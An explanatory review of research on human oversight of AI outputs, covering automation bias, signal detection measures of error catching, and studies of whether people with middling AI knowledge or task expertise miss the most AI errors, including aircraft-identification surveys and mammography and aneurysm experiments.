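# Do moderately skilled people miss the most AI errors? Expertise, over-trust and the choice of human raters and overseers

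## Catching an AI error: what is measured and what counts as expertise

Human oversight of AI means having people check what AI systems produce and step in when something is wrong. The European Union's AI Act requires it for high-risk systems, and Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, write that people in many fields now regard it as a critical and perhaps final safeguard. How well it works depends a good deal on who does the checking. Some researchers think that people with moderate knowledge over-trust AI most, and others think that expertise makes little difference, although it is natural to assume that more expert people catch more mistakes.

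Checking an AI's output can be simple clerical work. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) showed crowd workers tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. One table came with a statement that the company's 2020 Scope 3 emissions (indirect emissions, such as those from business travel) were 533 tonnes, "according to the AI", and the question "Is this correct?" The worker had to find the right row and year, check the figure against a short list of rules on the screen, and choose one of two answers.

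The researchers, not an AI, wrote the suggestions, copying the kinds of mistake that language models had made on similar tables. Such mistakes are called seeded errors, meaning known faults that researchers plant to test whether a person catches them. Each of the 2,784 workers judged ten tables. They caught garbled numbers 82% of the time, numbers from the wrong row or column about 77% of the time, and mistakes that took an understanding of the accounting rules to spot 31% of the time.

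### The four outcomes

These workers were overseers, people whose job is to judge whether an AI system's output is acceptable. The output is either right or wrong, and the overseer either accepts or rejects it.

| | Overseer accepts | Overseer rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **AI output is wrong** | Miss (over-reliance) | Catch |
| **AI output is right** | Correct acceptance | False alarm (under-reliance) |

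The terms vary from paper to paper. Beck and colleagues call a miss an undercorrection and a false alarm an overcorrection, while *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) uses over-reliance and under-reliance.

Two rates summarise the table. The catch rate is the share of wrong outputs that a person identifies as wrong, and the false alarm rate is the share of right outputs that the person rejects. Someone can do well on one and badly on the other. In the emissions experiment, only 21% of the workers accepted a correct suggestion about BlackBerry. To see that it was correct, they had to know about two ways of accounting for purchased electricity.

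Automation bias is relying on an automated system more than its accuracy warrants, which produces misses. Algorithm aversion is rejecting an automated system's advice when following it would do better, which produces false alarms. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015), the source of the second term, found that people often choose a human forecaster over an algorithm even after watching the algorithm do better. People lose confidence faster in an algorithm than in a human who makes the same mistake.

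A single decision is not enough to establish either bias, because a worker who passes a wrong emissions figure may trust the machine too much or may not know the rules. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) also points out that agreeing with an AI is not the same as relying on it, since a person might have reached the same wrong answer alone. Some experimenters therefore ask for the person's own answer first, then show the AI's and record who switches. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) counts over-reliance only when someone starts with the right answer, gets wrong advice and switches to the wrong answer. This is a cleaner measure of trust, but it leaves out everyone who was wrong from the start, and those misses do just as much damage. Since novices are presumably wrong from the start more often than experts, counting switches can rank the same people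 differently from counting all missed errors.

Skitka's *Automation*, a report to NASA on automated decision aids, divides the errors that automation bias produces into commission errors, in which a person acts on a machine's wrong advice, and omission errors, in which a person misses a problem because the machine did not flag it. (Omission errors fit the table above if silence counts as an output, since the absence of an alarm implies that all is well.) In Skitka's experiment, 80 undergraduates carried out simulated flight tasks, and half of them had an aid that announced events and recommended what to do. The aid failed to announce six of 100 events, and students who had it missed an average of 2.44 of those six, compared with 0.18 for students without it. On six other events, the aid gave a wrong instruction that the instruments contradicted. Students followed the wrong instruction an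 average of 3.92 times out of six, even though they knew that the instruments were always accurate and the aid was not.

The same students did better overall than those without an aid, responding correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84. They also underestimated the aid, guessing that it flagged about 81% of events when it actually flagged 94%. At least in this experiment, people's estimates of the aid's reliability would have been a poor guide to how often they made errors by following it. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of the experimental literature, likewise reports that imperfect aids lead people to make both omission and commission errors.

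The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues), written with guidance from experts nominated by more than 30 countries and international bodies, describes automation bias in much the same way. It defines the bias as relying too much on automated outputs while discounting contradictory information. The report says the size and persistence of the bias appear to vary with the task, the interface and accountability, but it does not list expertise. One of its main examples is the emissions experiment, in which workers were less likely to correct wrong suggestions if doing so took extra effort or if they already liked AI.

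Workers who had to type in the right figure whenever they objected to a suggestion missed more errors, but they also rejected fewer correct suggestions. Their accuracy was no worse, at 68% against 66% for the others. The extra work seems to have made people less likely to object in general, rather than worse at telling good figures from bad ones.

### Sensitivity and the threshold for objecting

Signal detection theory, a mathematical account of how people pick out a signal from noise, separately measures how well a person distinguishes wrong outputs from right ones and how readily they object. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) proposed it as a framework for studying how people detect AI errors in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*. Every output gives the overseer some evidence of an error. Wrong outputs tend to give more than right ones, but the two groups overlap. Sensitivity,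 written *d′*, is the distance between the two groups. The threshold, written *c*, is how much evidence the person needs before objecting.

$$d' = z(\text{catch rate}) - z(\text{false alarm rate})$$

$$c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[\,z(\text{catch rate}) + z(\text{false alarm rate})\,]$$

Here *z* turns a proportion into a position on a standard bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle: 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% about −1. The formulas assume that the evidence follows a bell curve of the same width for right and wrong outputs. A positive *c* means that the person is reluctant to object. (Some papers flip the sign. In *Beyond AI advice* (2026) a negative value marks a person who tends to accept what the AI proposes.)

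Suppose two overseers, Ana and Ben, each judge 100 wrong outputs and 100 right ones. Both catch 80 of the wrong ones, but Ana also rejects 10 of the right ones and Ben rejects 50. A test that reported only catch rates would score them equally, but Ana's *d′* is 0.84 − (−1.28), or 2.12, and Ben's is 0.84 − 0, or 0.84. If 5% of outputs were wrong, each would catch 40 of the 50 errors in every 1,000 outputs, but Ana would wrongly reject 95 right ones and Ben 475. Ben could raise his catch rate to 95% by rejecting 79% of the right outputs, without getting any better at telling wrong outputs from right ones.

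Something close to this happened in *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), which tested language models rather than people as overseers of restaurant recommendations. The models caught between 99.3% and 100% of the planted errors. But one model also wrongly rejected 58% of the correct recommendations, and this rose to 96% as the accompanying account of how the recommender made its choice became more detailed.

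Overall accuracy can mislead as well. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) warns that neither accuracy nor agreement with the AI reveals whether a person's threshold has moved. In the emissions experiment, workers with a low opinion of AI were more accurate than those who liked it. They caught more errors, but they also rejected more of the right suggestions. Four of the seven suggestions that counted towards the score were wrong, so a worker who rejected everything would score 57% and one who accepted everything 43%. More suspicious workers could therefore score higher even if they were no better at telling right suggestions from wrong ones.

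Where the threshold ought to sit depends on how common errors are and what each mistake costs. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) gives the standard rule, which is to object when the evidence is at least *β\** times as likely to come from a wrong output as from a right one:

$$\beta^* = \frac{P(\text{right})}{P(\text{wrong})} \times \frac{\text{value of a correct acceptance} + \text{cost of a false alarm}}{\text{value of a catch} + \text{cost of a miss}}$$

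If 5% of outputs are wrong and the stakes are equal for wrong and correct outputs, *β\** is 19, and the overseer should let a lot of mildly suspicious work through. If the stakes are nineteen times as large for wrong outputs, *β\** falls to 1. So an expert who objects less often than a novice may be responding sensibly to the error rate and the stakes.

Short tests make all of this hard to measure. A perfect catch rate has an infinite *z*, so researchers usually add 0.5 to each count and 1 to each total. With this correction, a worker who made no mistakes on the seven scored emissions tables would have a catch rate of 90%, a false alarm rate of 12.5% and a *d′* of about 2.4, barely distinguishable from Ana's.

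### Three kinds of expertise

Subject expertise is skill at the task itself, such as reading mammograms or knowing the rules of emissions accounting. AI knowledge is general familiarity with how AI works and fails. System experience is practice with the particular system the person oversees.

Domain expertise and AI expertise need not go together. A radiologist with twenty years of practice may never have used the hospital's new software, and an engineer who builds such software may be unable to read a scan. Gaube and colleagues therefore assign domain experts to judge individual outputs and developers to watch for technical faults, such as a slow decline in a model's performance. They add that oversight increasingly requires AI-specific skills, including understanding how models err.

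Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, list a user's knowledge, experience and familiarity with a technology among the influences on automation bias. One of their examples suggests that experience with a system can increase the bias as well as reduce it. In 2016 Jon McNeill, then president of Tesla, tried out the company's Autopilot driver-assistance system while busy with emails and calls. He wrote in an email, "I got so comfortable under Autopilot that I ended up blowing by exits". People learn about a system's faults from using it only if the faults show up, and when a system nearly always works, they mostly learn to relax.

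Researchers rarely measure all three, so the meaning of "intermediate" varies between studies. It refers to people between novices and experts on whatever scale a study uses. They might be second-year medical residents in one study and people with middling scores on a quiz about AI in another. A dip in performance among the residents would be weak evidence of a dip among the quiz-takers.

### What the curve could look like

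The relation between expertise and catch rate is monotonic if the catch rate rises with each step up in expertise, and flat if novices, intermediates and experts all catch about the same share of errors. It is non-monotonic if it changes direction, for instance by falling from novices to intermediates and then rising from intermediates to experts. A study needs at least three levels of expertise to tell these patterns apart. If novices catch 60% of errors and experts catch 80%, intermediates might catch 70% or 45%, and a study that compares only novices and experts cannot show which.

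It also matters what goes on the vertical axis. Take some invented numbers:

| | *d′* | False alarm rate | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 0.8 | 40% | 71% |
| Intermediates | 1.2 | 10% | 47% |
| Experts | 2.0 | 10% | 76% |

Sensitivity (*d′*) rises with each level of expertise, but the catch rate falls by a third among intermediates before recovering among experts, because intermediates are much less willing to object. If real intermediates follow this pattern, their problem is too much trust, and persuading them to object more readily could help. If their sensitivity also dips, the same advice would mostly replace misses with false alarms.

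### Where human judgment enters AI development

Overseers do more than check finished systems. Developers also use human judgments to build them. A rater is an overseer whose judgments serve as data for training or evaluating a model. Typically the rater reads two answers to the same request and picks the better one. Developers collect many such comparisons and use them to train a second model, the reward model, which scores answers. In the usual formula the chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B depends on the difference between their scores, *r*:

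$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Training adjusts the reward model's scores to fit the raters' choices as closely as possible. Developers then train the original model to produce answers that score highly. When raters miss an error, the reward model learns to give high scores to answers with that kind of error, and the original model learns to produce more of them. Random mistakes by individual raters partly cancel out over many comparisons, but mistakes that most raters share do not.

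Red-teamers try to make an AI system fail so that developers can fix the faults. Bengio and colleagues say the method's advantage over fixed tests is its flexibility, since a red team can design its attacks for the system it is testing. They also report that the team's make-up and instructions can significantly influence the results, and that a team's failure to find a problem does not mean the risk is low. A catch rate is harder to calculate for red-teaming than for the emissions experiment because nobody knows how many faults there were to find, unless someone planted them.

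Overseers cannot fully check some work, such as a very long proof or thousands of lines of code written by an AI agent. Scalable oversight methods are meant to let people supervise AI on tasks they could not judge unaided. Developers may split the work into pieces small enough for a person to judge, have a second AI system point out possible flaws, or have two systems argue opposite sides before a human judge. A person still has to accept or reject what they are shown, often with less subject expertise than the task demands.

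## The view that people with middling knowledge over-trust AI most

Someone who knows nothing about AI may be suspicious of it. Someone who has read some articles and used a few chatbots may feel that they understand it and accept too much of what it produces. A specialist has seen it fail often enough to know when to check. If this pattern holds, people with middling knowledge are the most likely to miss errors.

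Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, set out this theory for national security. They expect people with no background in AI to be averse to it, people with a limited background to rely on it too much, and people with a substantial background to rely on it about as much as its accuracy warrants. They think people in the middle have learned enough about AI to feel sure they understand it, but too little to recognise its limits. To show that misplaced trust can be deadly, they cite two accidents in 2003 in which faults in the Patriot missile's automated tracking and identification systems, along with a practice of defaulting to the automatic settings, contributed to three deaths.

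The prediction is mainly about people's threshold for objecting. Whether they also get better at spotting errors as they learn is a separate question, and the answer determines whether over-trust produces a dip in the catch rate.

### The beginner's bubble

The theory borrows from psychology. Sanchez and Dunning (2018), in *Overconfidence among beginners*, ran six studies of how confidence changes as people learn. In four of them, participants learned a task from scratch, such as diagnosing fictitious "zombie diseases" from physical symptoms. Ballantyne and Dunning (2022), in *Skeptics say, 'Do your own research.' It's not that simple*, explain that participants judged whether each patient was healthy or sick and then learned whether they were right. The symptoms were helpful but imperfect, so even a skilled participant had reason for some doubt.

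Duke's *Bad News in the Event of a Zombie Apocalypse* repeats figures from an article that Sanchez and Dunning wrote for a general audience. Participants began cautiously, estimating their accuracy at 50% when it was 55%. After a few more correct diagnoses, they estimated it at 73%, although they were still right less than 60% of the time. Sanchez and Dunning call this surge in confidence the "beginner's bubble".

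Confidence then levelled off as new cases challenged the participants' early ideas, and later it began to climb again. Accuracy rose slowly throughout. The gap between the two narrowed because accuracy started to catch up, and confidence never collapsed. This pattern is not enough to support Horowitz and Kahn's view, because they expect well-informed people to rely on AI less than people with middling knowledge do.

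Ballantyne, Celniker and Dunning (2022), in *Do Your Own Research*, explain how beginners become overconfident. Beginners quickly form a theory of how to do a task from a few cases that involve a good deal of luck. The theory looks right at the time, so they become confident in it. The paper compares this with tossing two coins five times each. If one comes up heads every time and the other gives three heads and two tails, most people feel ready to judge the first coin, but five tosses are too few to tell the coins apart. More feedback usually corrects a beginner's theory, but only if the feedback is good enough to show where the theory fails.

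Something similar seems to happen outside the laboratory. Sanchez and Dunning's other two studies looked at financial literacy across adulthood. People's ratings of their own knowledge rose sharply among young adults and then stayed level until late in life, while actual knowledge rose slowly and steadily. Dunning described another case in a talk that appears in Patton and Dunning (2026), *Why Do Fools Think They Are Wise?* At the end of a university course in psychology and law, 83% of students claimed some knowledge of concepts the researchers had made up, far more than in a comparison class. *A Little Bit of Science Knowledge Is a Dangerous Thing*, in Nautilus, reports on an analysis by Joana Gonçalves de Sá and colleagues of four large surveys of scientific knowledge in the United States and Europe, spanning 30 years. The most overconfident respondents had a fair amount of knowledge.

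Other research finds that the least skilled people are the most overconfident. This is the Dunning-Kruger effect, which Justin Kruger and David Dunning described in 1999, in which people who lack a skill also lack what they would need to notice that they lack it. In his talk, Dunning gives the example of medical students on an obstetrics rotation, some of whom were getting Ds and Fs on the final exam but thought they were getting a B or B minus. APS Observer's *Is Overconfidence Avoidable?* describes a 2025 survey of about 3,000 tournament chess players, in which the weakest players overestimated their ratings the most.

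The two findings conflict less than they seem to. *The psychology of being a beginner* distinguishes rank beginners, who have learned nothing yet, from experienced beginners, who have learned a little. Even a weak tournament player has played a lot of chess, and a failing medical student has sat through years of lectures. So people at the bottom of a scale that covers only chess players or medical students may be somewhere in the middle of a scale that covers everyone.

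In the APS Observer article, Sanchez thinks the doctors least prone to the bubble are those fresh out of medical school and those with a lot of experience. New doctors are less prone because "when they don't know something, they're going to go ask somebody", and experienced doctors because they know the answer. The doctors most at risk are those who have stopped asking but do not yet know the answer.

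These studies measured people's confidence in themselves, and none involved an AI system. Self-confidence might just as easily lead someone to ignore a machine's advice as to follow it. Horowitz and Kahn further assumed that people who know a little about AI also become overconfident in the AI, and they tested this directly.

### Nine thousand people identify aircraft

Horowitz and Kahn surveyed about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries: Australia, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden, the United Kingdom and the United States. The samples were nationally representative except in Russia and China, where they covered only people in cities. Respondents had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or to an enemy, using features such as the shape of the wings and tail.

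Each respondent first did five untimed practice rounds, with feedback after every answer, and then ten rounds with a limit of either 10 or 7 seconds. In the timed rounds, the pictures hid some of the features partly or completely. After answering, respondents usually received a recommendation from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could then keep or change their answer. In the other rounds they received no advice, and their first answer stood. The researchers described the adviser either as extensively tested and trained for the job or as still in testing and training. They randomly assigned the type of adviser, the description and whether the advice was right.

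The researchers measured background in AI with an index from 0 to 1 that combined three scores. Familiarity made up 40% of the index and covered how much a person had heard or read about AI. Experience made up another 40% and covered programming and whether people had used various applications and recognised them as AI. Knowledge made up the remaining 20% and came from a two-question quiz. The researchers gave the quiz less weight because it was so hard that only 25 of the 9,016 respondents got both questions completely right.

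The main outcome was whether people switched their answer after seeing the advice. Horowitz and Kahn estimated the chance of switching after AI advice at different levels of background, holding other characteristics at their averages:

| Measure of AI background | Lowest score | Peak | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall index | 20% | 25% | 16% |
| Familiarity | 19% | 29% | 22% |
| Knowledge | 22% | 25% | 16% |
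| Experience | 20% | 25% | 18% |

All four measures show the predicted rise and fall. The gap between the lowest score and the peak is a modest five percentage points for the overall index and twice that for familiarity. The larger gap for familiarity fits the theory quite well, since someone can become familiar with AI through news reports and conversation without learning much about how it fails.

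In the raw data, switching was most common around the average index score, which was only about 0.2, so "middling" here means something like an ordinary member of the public rather than a half-trained specialist. The percentages in the table come from a fitted curve, which peaks higher, at about 0.42. The curve's 16% figure seems to be for a perfect score, which nobody achieved, so the drop at the top is less certain than it looks.

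Skill at the task also had an effect. Among people who received AI advice, those who got none of the practice rounds right switched more than 25% of the time, and those who got all five right switched 18% of the time. The best performers switched about 20% of the time when the survey described the AI as well tested and 16% when it described the AI as still in training. People who had done badly in practice switched at about the same rate with either description.

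### What switching can and cannot show

Horowitz and Kahn counted every change of answer, whether the advice was right or wrong, so a switch from a wrong answer to a right one counted the same as the reverse. The switching rate therefore doesn't measure how often people caught AI errors or how often they raised false alarms.

It also understates how often people switched when the AI disagreed with them. There were only two possible answers and the advice was right about half the time, so it would have agreed with a respondent's first answer in about half the rounds. People have little reason to switch when the AI agrees with them. If nobody did, a switching rate of 25% means that people switched in about half of the rounds where the AI disagreed. On the same assumption, the 20% at the bottom of the scale becomes about 40%, and the 16% at the top about 32%.

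The AI was right half the time on a two-way choice, which is no better than guessing, so any reliance on it was more than its accuracy warranted. But respondents had no way of knowing this, and the survey had told some of them that the AI was well tested. Most of them were also not good at the task. They got an average of 2.65 out of five practice rounds right, and guessing would have produced 2.5. It is reasonable for someone who can barely tell the aircraft apart to accept advice from a system they have been told is well tested.

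The two ends of the curve also pose a problem for the theory, in which the least informed people are averse to AI and the best informed are well calibrated. On the overall index, the best informed switched less often than the least informed (16% against 20%), so by switching alone they look more averse. Distrust probably doesn't explain this, since people with more background in AI tended to trust it more. The best informed may have chosen better when to switch, or they may have been surer of their first answers.

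Horowitz and Kahn have one result that separates good switches from bad ones. Among people who got fewer than three practice rounds right, they looked at switches that either corrected a wrong answer or spoiled a right one. The share that were corrections rose with AI background, from around 50% to nearly 70%. This is better evidence than the switching rates are that knowing about AI helps people use its advice. But they describe an improvement with background and do not mention a low point in the middle. Intermediates may have followed the AI more often than novices and still been no worse at choosing when to follow it.

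### The West Point follow-up

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026) repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at the United States Military Academy at West Point. They compared the cadets with 702 civilians from the original survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The cadets knew more about AI, averaging 0.41 on a revised version of the background index against 0.25 for the civilians. They were also much better at the task, getting 77% of practice rounds right against the civilians' 52%.

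This time the researchers took account of whether the advice was right. They used only the easier rounds, in which respondents could check the aircraft against a guide. Cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of trials, and civilians in 9.0%. The two groups rejected right advice almost equally often, cadets in 44.4% of trials and civilians in 45.1%.

Those percentages probably understate how often people followed wrong advice. The cadets' figures cover 516 trials, about the number of easier rounds in which they would have received any AI advice, right or wrong. The advice was wrong in only about half of those rounds, so the rates of following wrong advice should be roughly twice as high. A separate analysis of wrong-advice trials alone, adjusted for differences between the groups, gives rates of 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for civilians. The cadets' advantage is much the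 same in both analyses.

The figures for rejecting right advice are harder to accept. If the AI's advice was right in half of the 516 trials, a figure of 44.4% of all trials would mean that cadets rejected nearly 90% of the right advice. A cadet could reject right advice only after first giving a wrong answer, and cadets who got 77% of practice rounds right are unlikely to have been wrong that often. The count probably includes many trials in which the cadet was already right, the AI agreed, and the cadet kept the answer. If so, the two groups' similar figures are poor evidence that they were equally averse to AI.

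Kahn and colleagues use the curve to explain why cadets followed wrong advice less often. They suggest that cadets have moved past the stage where a little knowledge produces too much trust, and that West Point's teaching on AI and high-stakes decisions may have helped. Two other results fit this explanation. Cadets switched nearly twice as often when told the adviser was well tested as when told it was still in training, while civilians hardly distinguished between the two. Cadets were also more likely to disagree than agree that AI is on balance more accurate than humans, while civilians clearly leaned toward agreeing.

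But the comparison cannot establish a curve, because it has only two groups. Nor is it clear that the cadets are past the peak. Their average score of 0.41 is well beyond the point where switching was most common in the original raw data, but it is almost exactly where the original fitted curve reaches its top. (The researchers also changed how they calculated the index between the two studies, so the scores are only roughly comparable.)

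In the wrong-advice trials, a person's AI background had no significant effect after controlling for their group. This is some evidence against the idea that knowledge of AI explains the cadets' advantage. It does not rule out a curve in which errors rise from novices to intermediates and then fall, because the researchers fitted only a straight line, and the best straight line through such a curve can be nearly flat. They could have tested for a curve by adding the square of the background score, as Horowitz and Kahn had done in the original study, but they did not.

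The cadets differ from the civilians in many other ways. They all attend an American military academy, while the civilians came from nine countries. More of them were men, 72% against 43%. The civilians answered in 2022 and the cadets three years later, by which time many more people had used AI tools. Fewer than half of the cadets the researchers contacted completed the survey, and those who did received a small course credit. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot show that training caused the difference. Their experiment covers commission errors but not omission errors.

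### When over-trust would lower the catch rate

Suppose that Horowitz and Kahn are right and people with middling knowledge do trust AI most. They might still catch more errors than novices, because they also know more. A simple model separates the two effects. To catch an error, a person has to check the output, and the check has to reveal the error:

$$\text{catch rate} = c \times d$$

Here *c* is the chance that the person checks a wrong output, and *d* is the chance that a check reveals what is wrong with it. (This *c* is not the threshold in signal detection theory.) Too much trust lowers *c*, and knowledge raises *d*. Sanchez's new doctor has a high *c*, and her experienced doctor has a high *d*.

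With some invented numbers, the catch rate can dip or rise depending only on how often intermediates check:

| | Chance of checking (*c*) | Chance a check reveals the error (*d*) | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.18 |
| Intermediate, very trusting | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.16 |
| Intermediate, mildly trusting | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.28 |
| Expert | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.56 |

Both intermediates check less often than the novice and are twice as good at spotting an error when they do. The very trusting one catches slightly fewer errors than the novice, and the mildly trusting one catches over half as many again. For intermediates to do worse than novices, checking has to fall proportionally faster than detection improves:

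$$\frac{c_{\text{intermediate}}}{c_{\text{novice}}} < \frac{d_{\text{novice}}}{d_{\text{intermediate}}}$$

In this example detection doubles, so the intermediate does worse than the novice only if checking falls by more than half, from 0.9 to below 0.45. If detection rose only from 0.2 to 0.25, a fall to just below 0.72 would be enough, and the mildly trusting intermediate would also do slightly worse than the novice (0.175 against 0.18).

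There is some evidence that *d* rises with knowledge. In his talk, Dunning describes an experiment in which people read scientific statements, some of which had been reversed to make them false. People who knew more science were somewhat better at recognising the true statements, but their main advantage was in rejecting the false ones. This is encouraging for overseers with some subject expertise, since much of their job is rejecting false statements.

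The evidence on *c* is thinner. In *Students Leave Intro Courses Thinking They Know More Than They Do*, a release from the operations research association INFORMS, Dunning warns that people who think they have mastered a topic may be less likely to seek help. Horowitz and Kahn recorded people's answers but not whether they had looked at the aircraft again before deciding.

Their switching rates still give a rough idea of how large the effect might be. Suppose that people who kept their first answer when the AI disagreed had checked it, and those who switched had not. People with the least AI background would have checked about 60% of the time, and those at the level where switching peaked about 50%. *d* would have to improve by one-fifth to offset that drop. If people are grouped by familiarity instead, checking would fall from about 62% to 42%, and *d* would have to improve by nearly half.

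Whether *d* improves by that much depends on what people are learning. Someone who reads about AI in the news may trust it more but gets no better at recognising enemy aircraft, so even a small drop in checking could produce a dip. A trainee radiologist who is learning to read scans while getting used to an AI tool may get several times better at detection, which would help offset the extra trust.

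The model leaves out people who reject an output without checking it. A suspicious novice who does this will catch some errors by luck but will also reject some correct outputs. Intermediates will then look worse than novices even if they check just as often. To distinguish this effect from a real decline in oversight, an experiment would need to count false alarms and ideally record who checked.

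The model also predicts that if over-trust does make people of middling knowledge worse than novices at catching errors, the dip should show up most clearly on errors that anyone could have caught by looking. In the emissions experiment by Beck and colleagues, workers needed almost no accounting knowledge to spot a garbled number. Learning the subject would therefore barely raise *d*, and a modest drop in checking would be enough to make intermediates worse than novices. For mistakes that took an understanding of the accounting rules to spot, a little knowledge could multiply *d*, so a modest drop in checking might not be enough.

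## The view that each step up in expertise helps

Horowitz and Kahn's curve concerns how much people know about AI. Many medical researchers look instead at how skilled people are at the task itself, and expect each increase in skill to make an overseer less likely to be misled by a machine's mistakes. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) connects this expectation to the theory of technology dominance, which Vicky Arnold and Steve Sutton put forward in 1998. According to the theory, people with little experience of a task are the most likely to rely too much on a decision aid.

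### Why experts might resist bad advice

An expert often has an opinion before seeing the AI's. Ziadeh and Knoche write in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) that domain experts can often decide from the raw data, for example by choosing a treatment after looking at a patient's records. These experts want an AI to confirm or challenge a view they already hold. A novice may have no view to compare with the AI's.

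Experts also tend to be more confident in their own answers. Rosbach's paper cites 1992 work by John Lee and Neville Moray, who found that people follow a machine when they trust it more than they trust themselves.

Finally, experts know more of the signs that something is wrong. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (2026) summarises research in which experts accessed relevant knowledge faster than novices and were better at ignoring irrelevant information. It adds that clinicians sometimes show the same biases as everyone else, including automation bias and overconfidence.

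In the model from the previous section, knowing more signs of error raises *d*, the chance that a check reveals the error. Already having an answer of one's own should raise *c*, the chance of checking at all, because comparing it with the AI's answer is itself a check. If *c* and *d* both rise with experience, the catch rate cannot dip.

### Mammograms with planted mistakes

The best-known evidence comes from *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and gave each one a category on BI-RADS, the standard scale for describing breast images. The category helps doctors decide what to do next. Beside each image, the radiologists saw a category that they believed came from an AI system, but the researchers had chosen it. The suggestion was right for all of the first ten mammograms, which gave the supposed AI some credibility,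 and wrong for 12 of the next 40.

RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America, gives the size of each group, and *Breast radiologists impacted by automation bias when using AI* (2023) gives their average experience:

| Group | Readers | Average experience | Accuracy, AI right | Accuracy, AI wrong | Drop (points) |
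|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 2.8 years | 79.7% | 19.8% | 59.9 |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 5.4 years | 81.3% | 24.8% | 56.5 |
| Very experienced | 5 | 15.2 years | 82.3% | 45.5% | 36.8 |

Accuracy under wrong advice rose by about two percentage points per year of experience, both early and late in a career. The middle group did only a little better than the inexperienced readers and much worse than the very experienced ones, but it was only 2.6 years ahead of the first group and almost ten years behind the last. A straight line between the inexperienced and very experienced groups would put the middle group, with 5.4 years of experience, at about 25%, which is almost exactly what it scored.

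The figures also show that the experienced readers were better at judging when to reject the AI's suggestions, not just more willing to reject them. A reader who gave the wrong category when the AI was right must have rejected a correct suggestion, so the false alarm rates were about 20%, 19% and 18%, from least to most experienced. A reader who gave the right category when the AI was wrong must have rejected a wrong suggestion, so the catch rates were at least 20%, 25% and 45%. They could be higher, because some readers may have rejected the AI's category and then chosen another wrong one. With the minimum catch rates, *d′* is about 0, 0.2 and 0.8, which suggests that the inexperienced readers could hardly tell the AI's good suggestions from its bad ones.

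The middle group had a larger lead over inexperienced readers on another of the study's measures. When the AI suggested too high a category, which can lead to needless follow-up tests, the "degree of bias" towards its suggestion averaged 4.0 among inexperienced readers, 2.4 in the middle group and 1.2 among the very experienced.

As expected, the inexperienced readers were also less confident in their ratings than the other two groups. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (2026) points out that radiology trainees are still developing their pattern recognition, diagnostic thresholds and confidence, so it is hard to say which of these makes them follow bad advice.

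Even the very experienced readers gave the wrong category more than half the time when the AI was wrong. Lead author Thomas Dratsch said in the press release that this surprised him. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, concludes that experience weakened the effect but did not remove it. Sánchez also cautions that the study's AI was wrong far more often than systems in clinical use, and that the readings had no consequences for patients. There were also only five very experienced readers, which makes it harder to judge how errors change with expertise.

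*AI can mislead radiologists* (2026), a study led by Filippo Pesapane at the European Institute of Oncology in Milan, found the same order of readers. It tested six breast radiologists, two at each of three levels of experience, and the researchers shifted 30% of the AI's recommendations by one category. When the AI's advice came first, the least experienced pair followed it into error in 41.7% of the altered cases and the most experienced pair in 30.0%. The total for all six, 65 out of 180, implies about 37% for the middle pair.

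Pesapane's study also tested whether it helps readers to record their own judgment before seeing the AI's. When they did, they still abandoned a correct judgment for the AI's wrong one in 33.9% of the altered cases, only slightly below the 36.1% error rate when they saw the AI's advice first. This weakens the idea that experts do better because they already have an opinion. Having one seems to offer little protection unless the person also has good reason to stick to it.

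### Better at the task, or harder to sway?

Dratsch and colleagues compared radiologists' readings when the AI's advice was right with their readings when it was wrong, but had no readings made without AI. The very experienced radiologists may have resisted the AI's advice, or they may have been better at reading those mammograms. To tell which, researchers need to know how the same radiologists read the same images without AI.

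Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025), in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, had nine radiologists check 20 brain scans for aneurysms, which are bulges in an artery that can burst. Each radiologist read every scan once with a commercial AI product and once without it, at least four weeks apart. The AI had flagged something harmless as an aneurysm in ten of the scans. The three inexperienced readers were trainees with a year or less in neuroradiology, the three with intermediate experience were qualified radiologists, and the three most experienced were qualified neuroradiologists.

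The table shows how often each group rated the falsely flagged spots "unremarkable", meaning that they were certain there was no aneurysm:

| Group | Without AI | With AI's false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 63.3% | 23.3% |
| Moderately experienced | 60.0% | 46.7% |
| Very experienced | 63.3% | 63.3% |

Each percentage comes from only 30 ratings, so the middle group's fall amounts to four ratings, and only the inexperienced group's change was statistically significant. The AI swayed the trainees most, and differences in how the groups rated these spots unaided cannot explain why they ended up so far apart, because all three started out almost level.

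The equal starting points may hide a difference, though. Without the AI, the trainees missed 31% of the real aneurysms, so they probably had not noticed some of the spots they rated unremarkable. A trainee who first sees a spot when the AI flags it has no earlier judgment to weigh against the AI's, unlike a neuroradiologist who has already looked at the spot and dismissed it.

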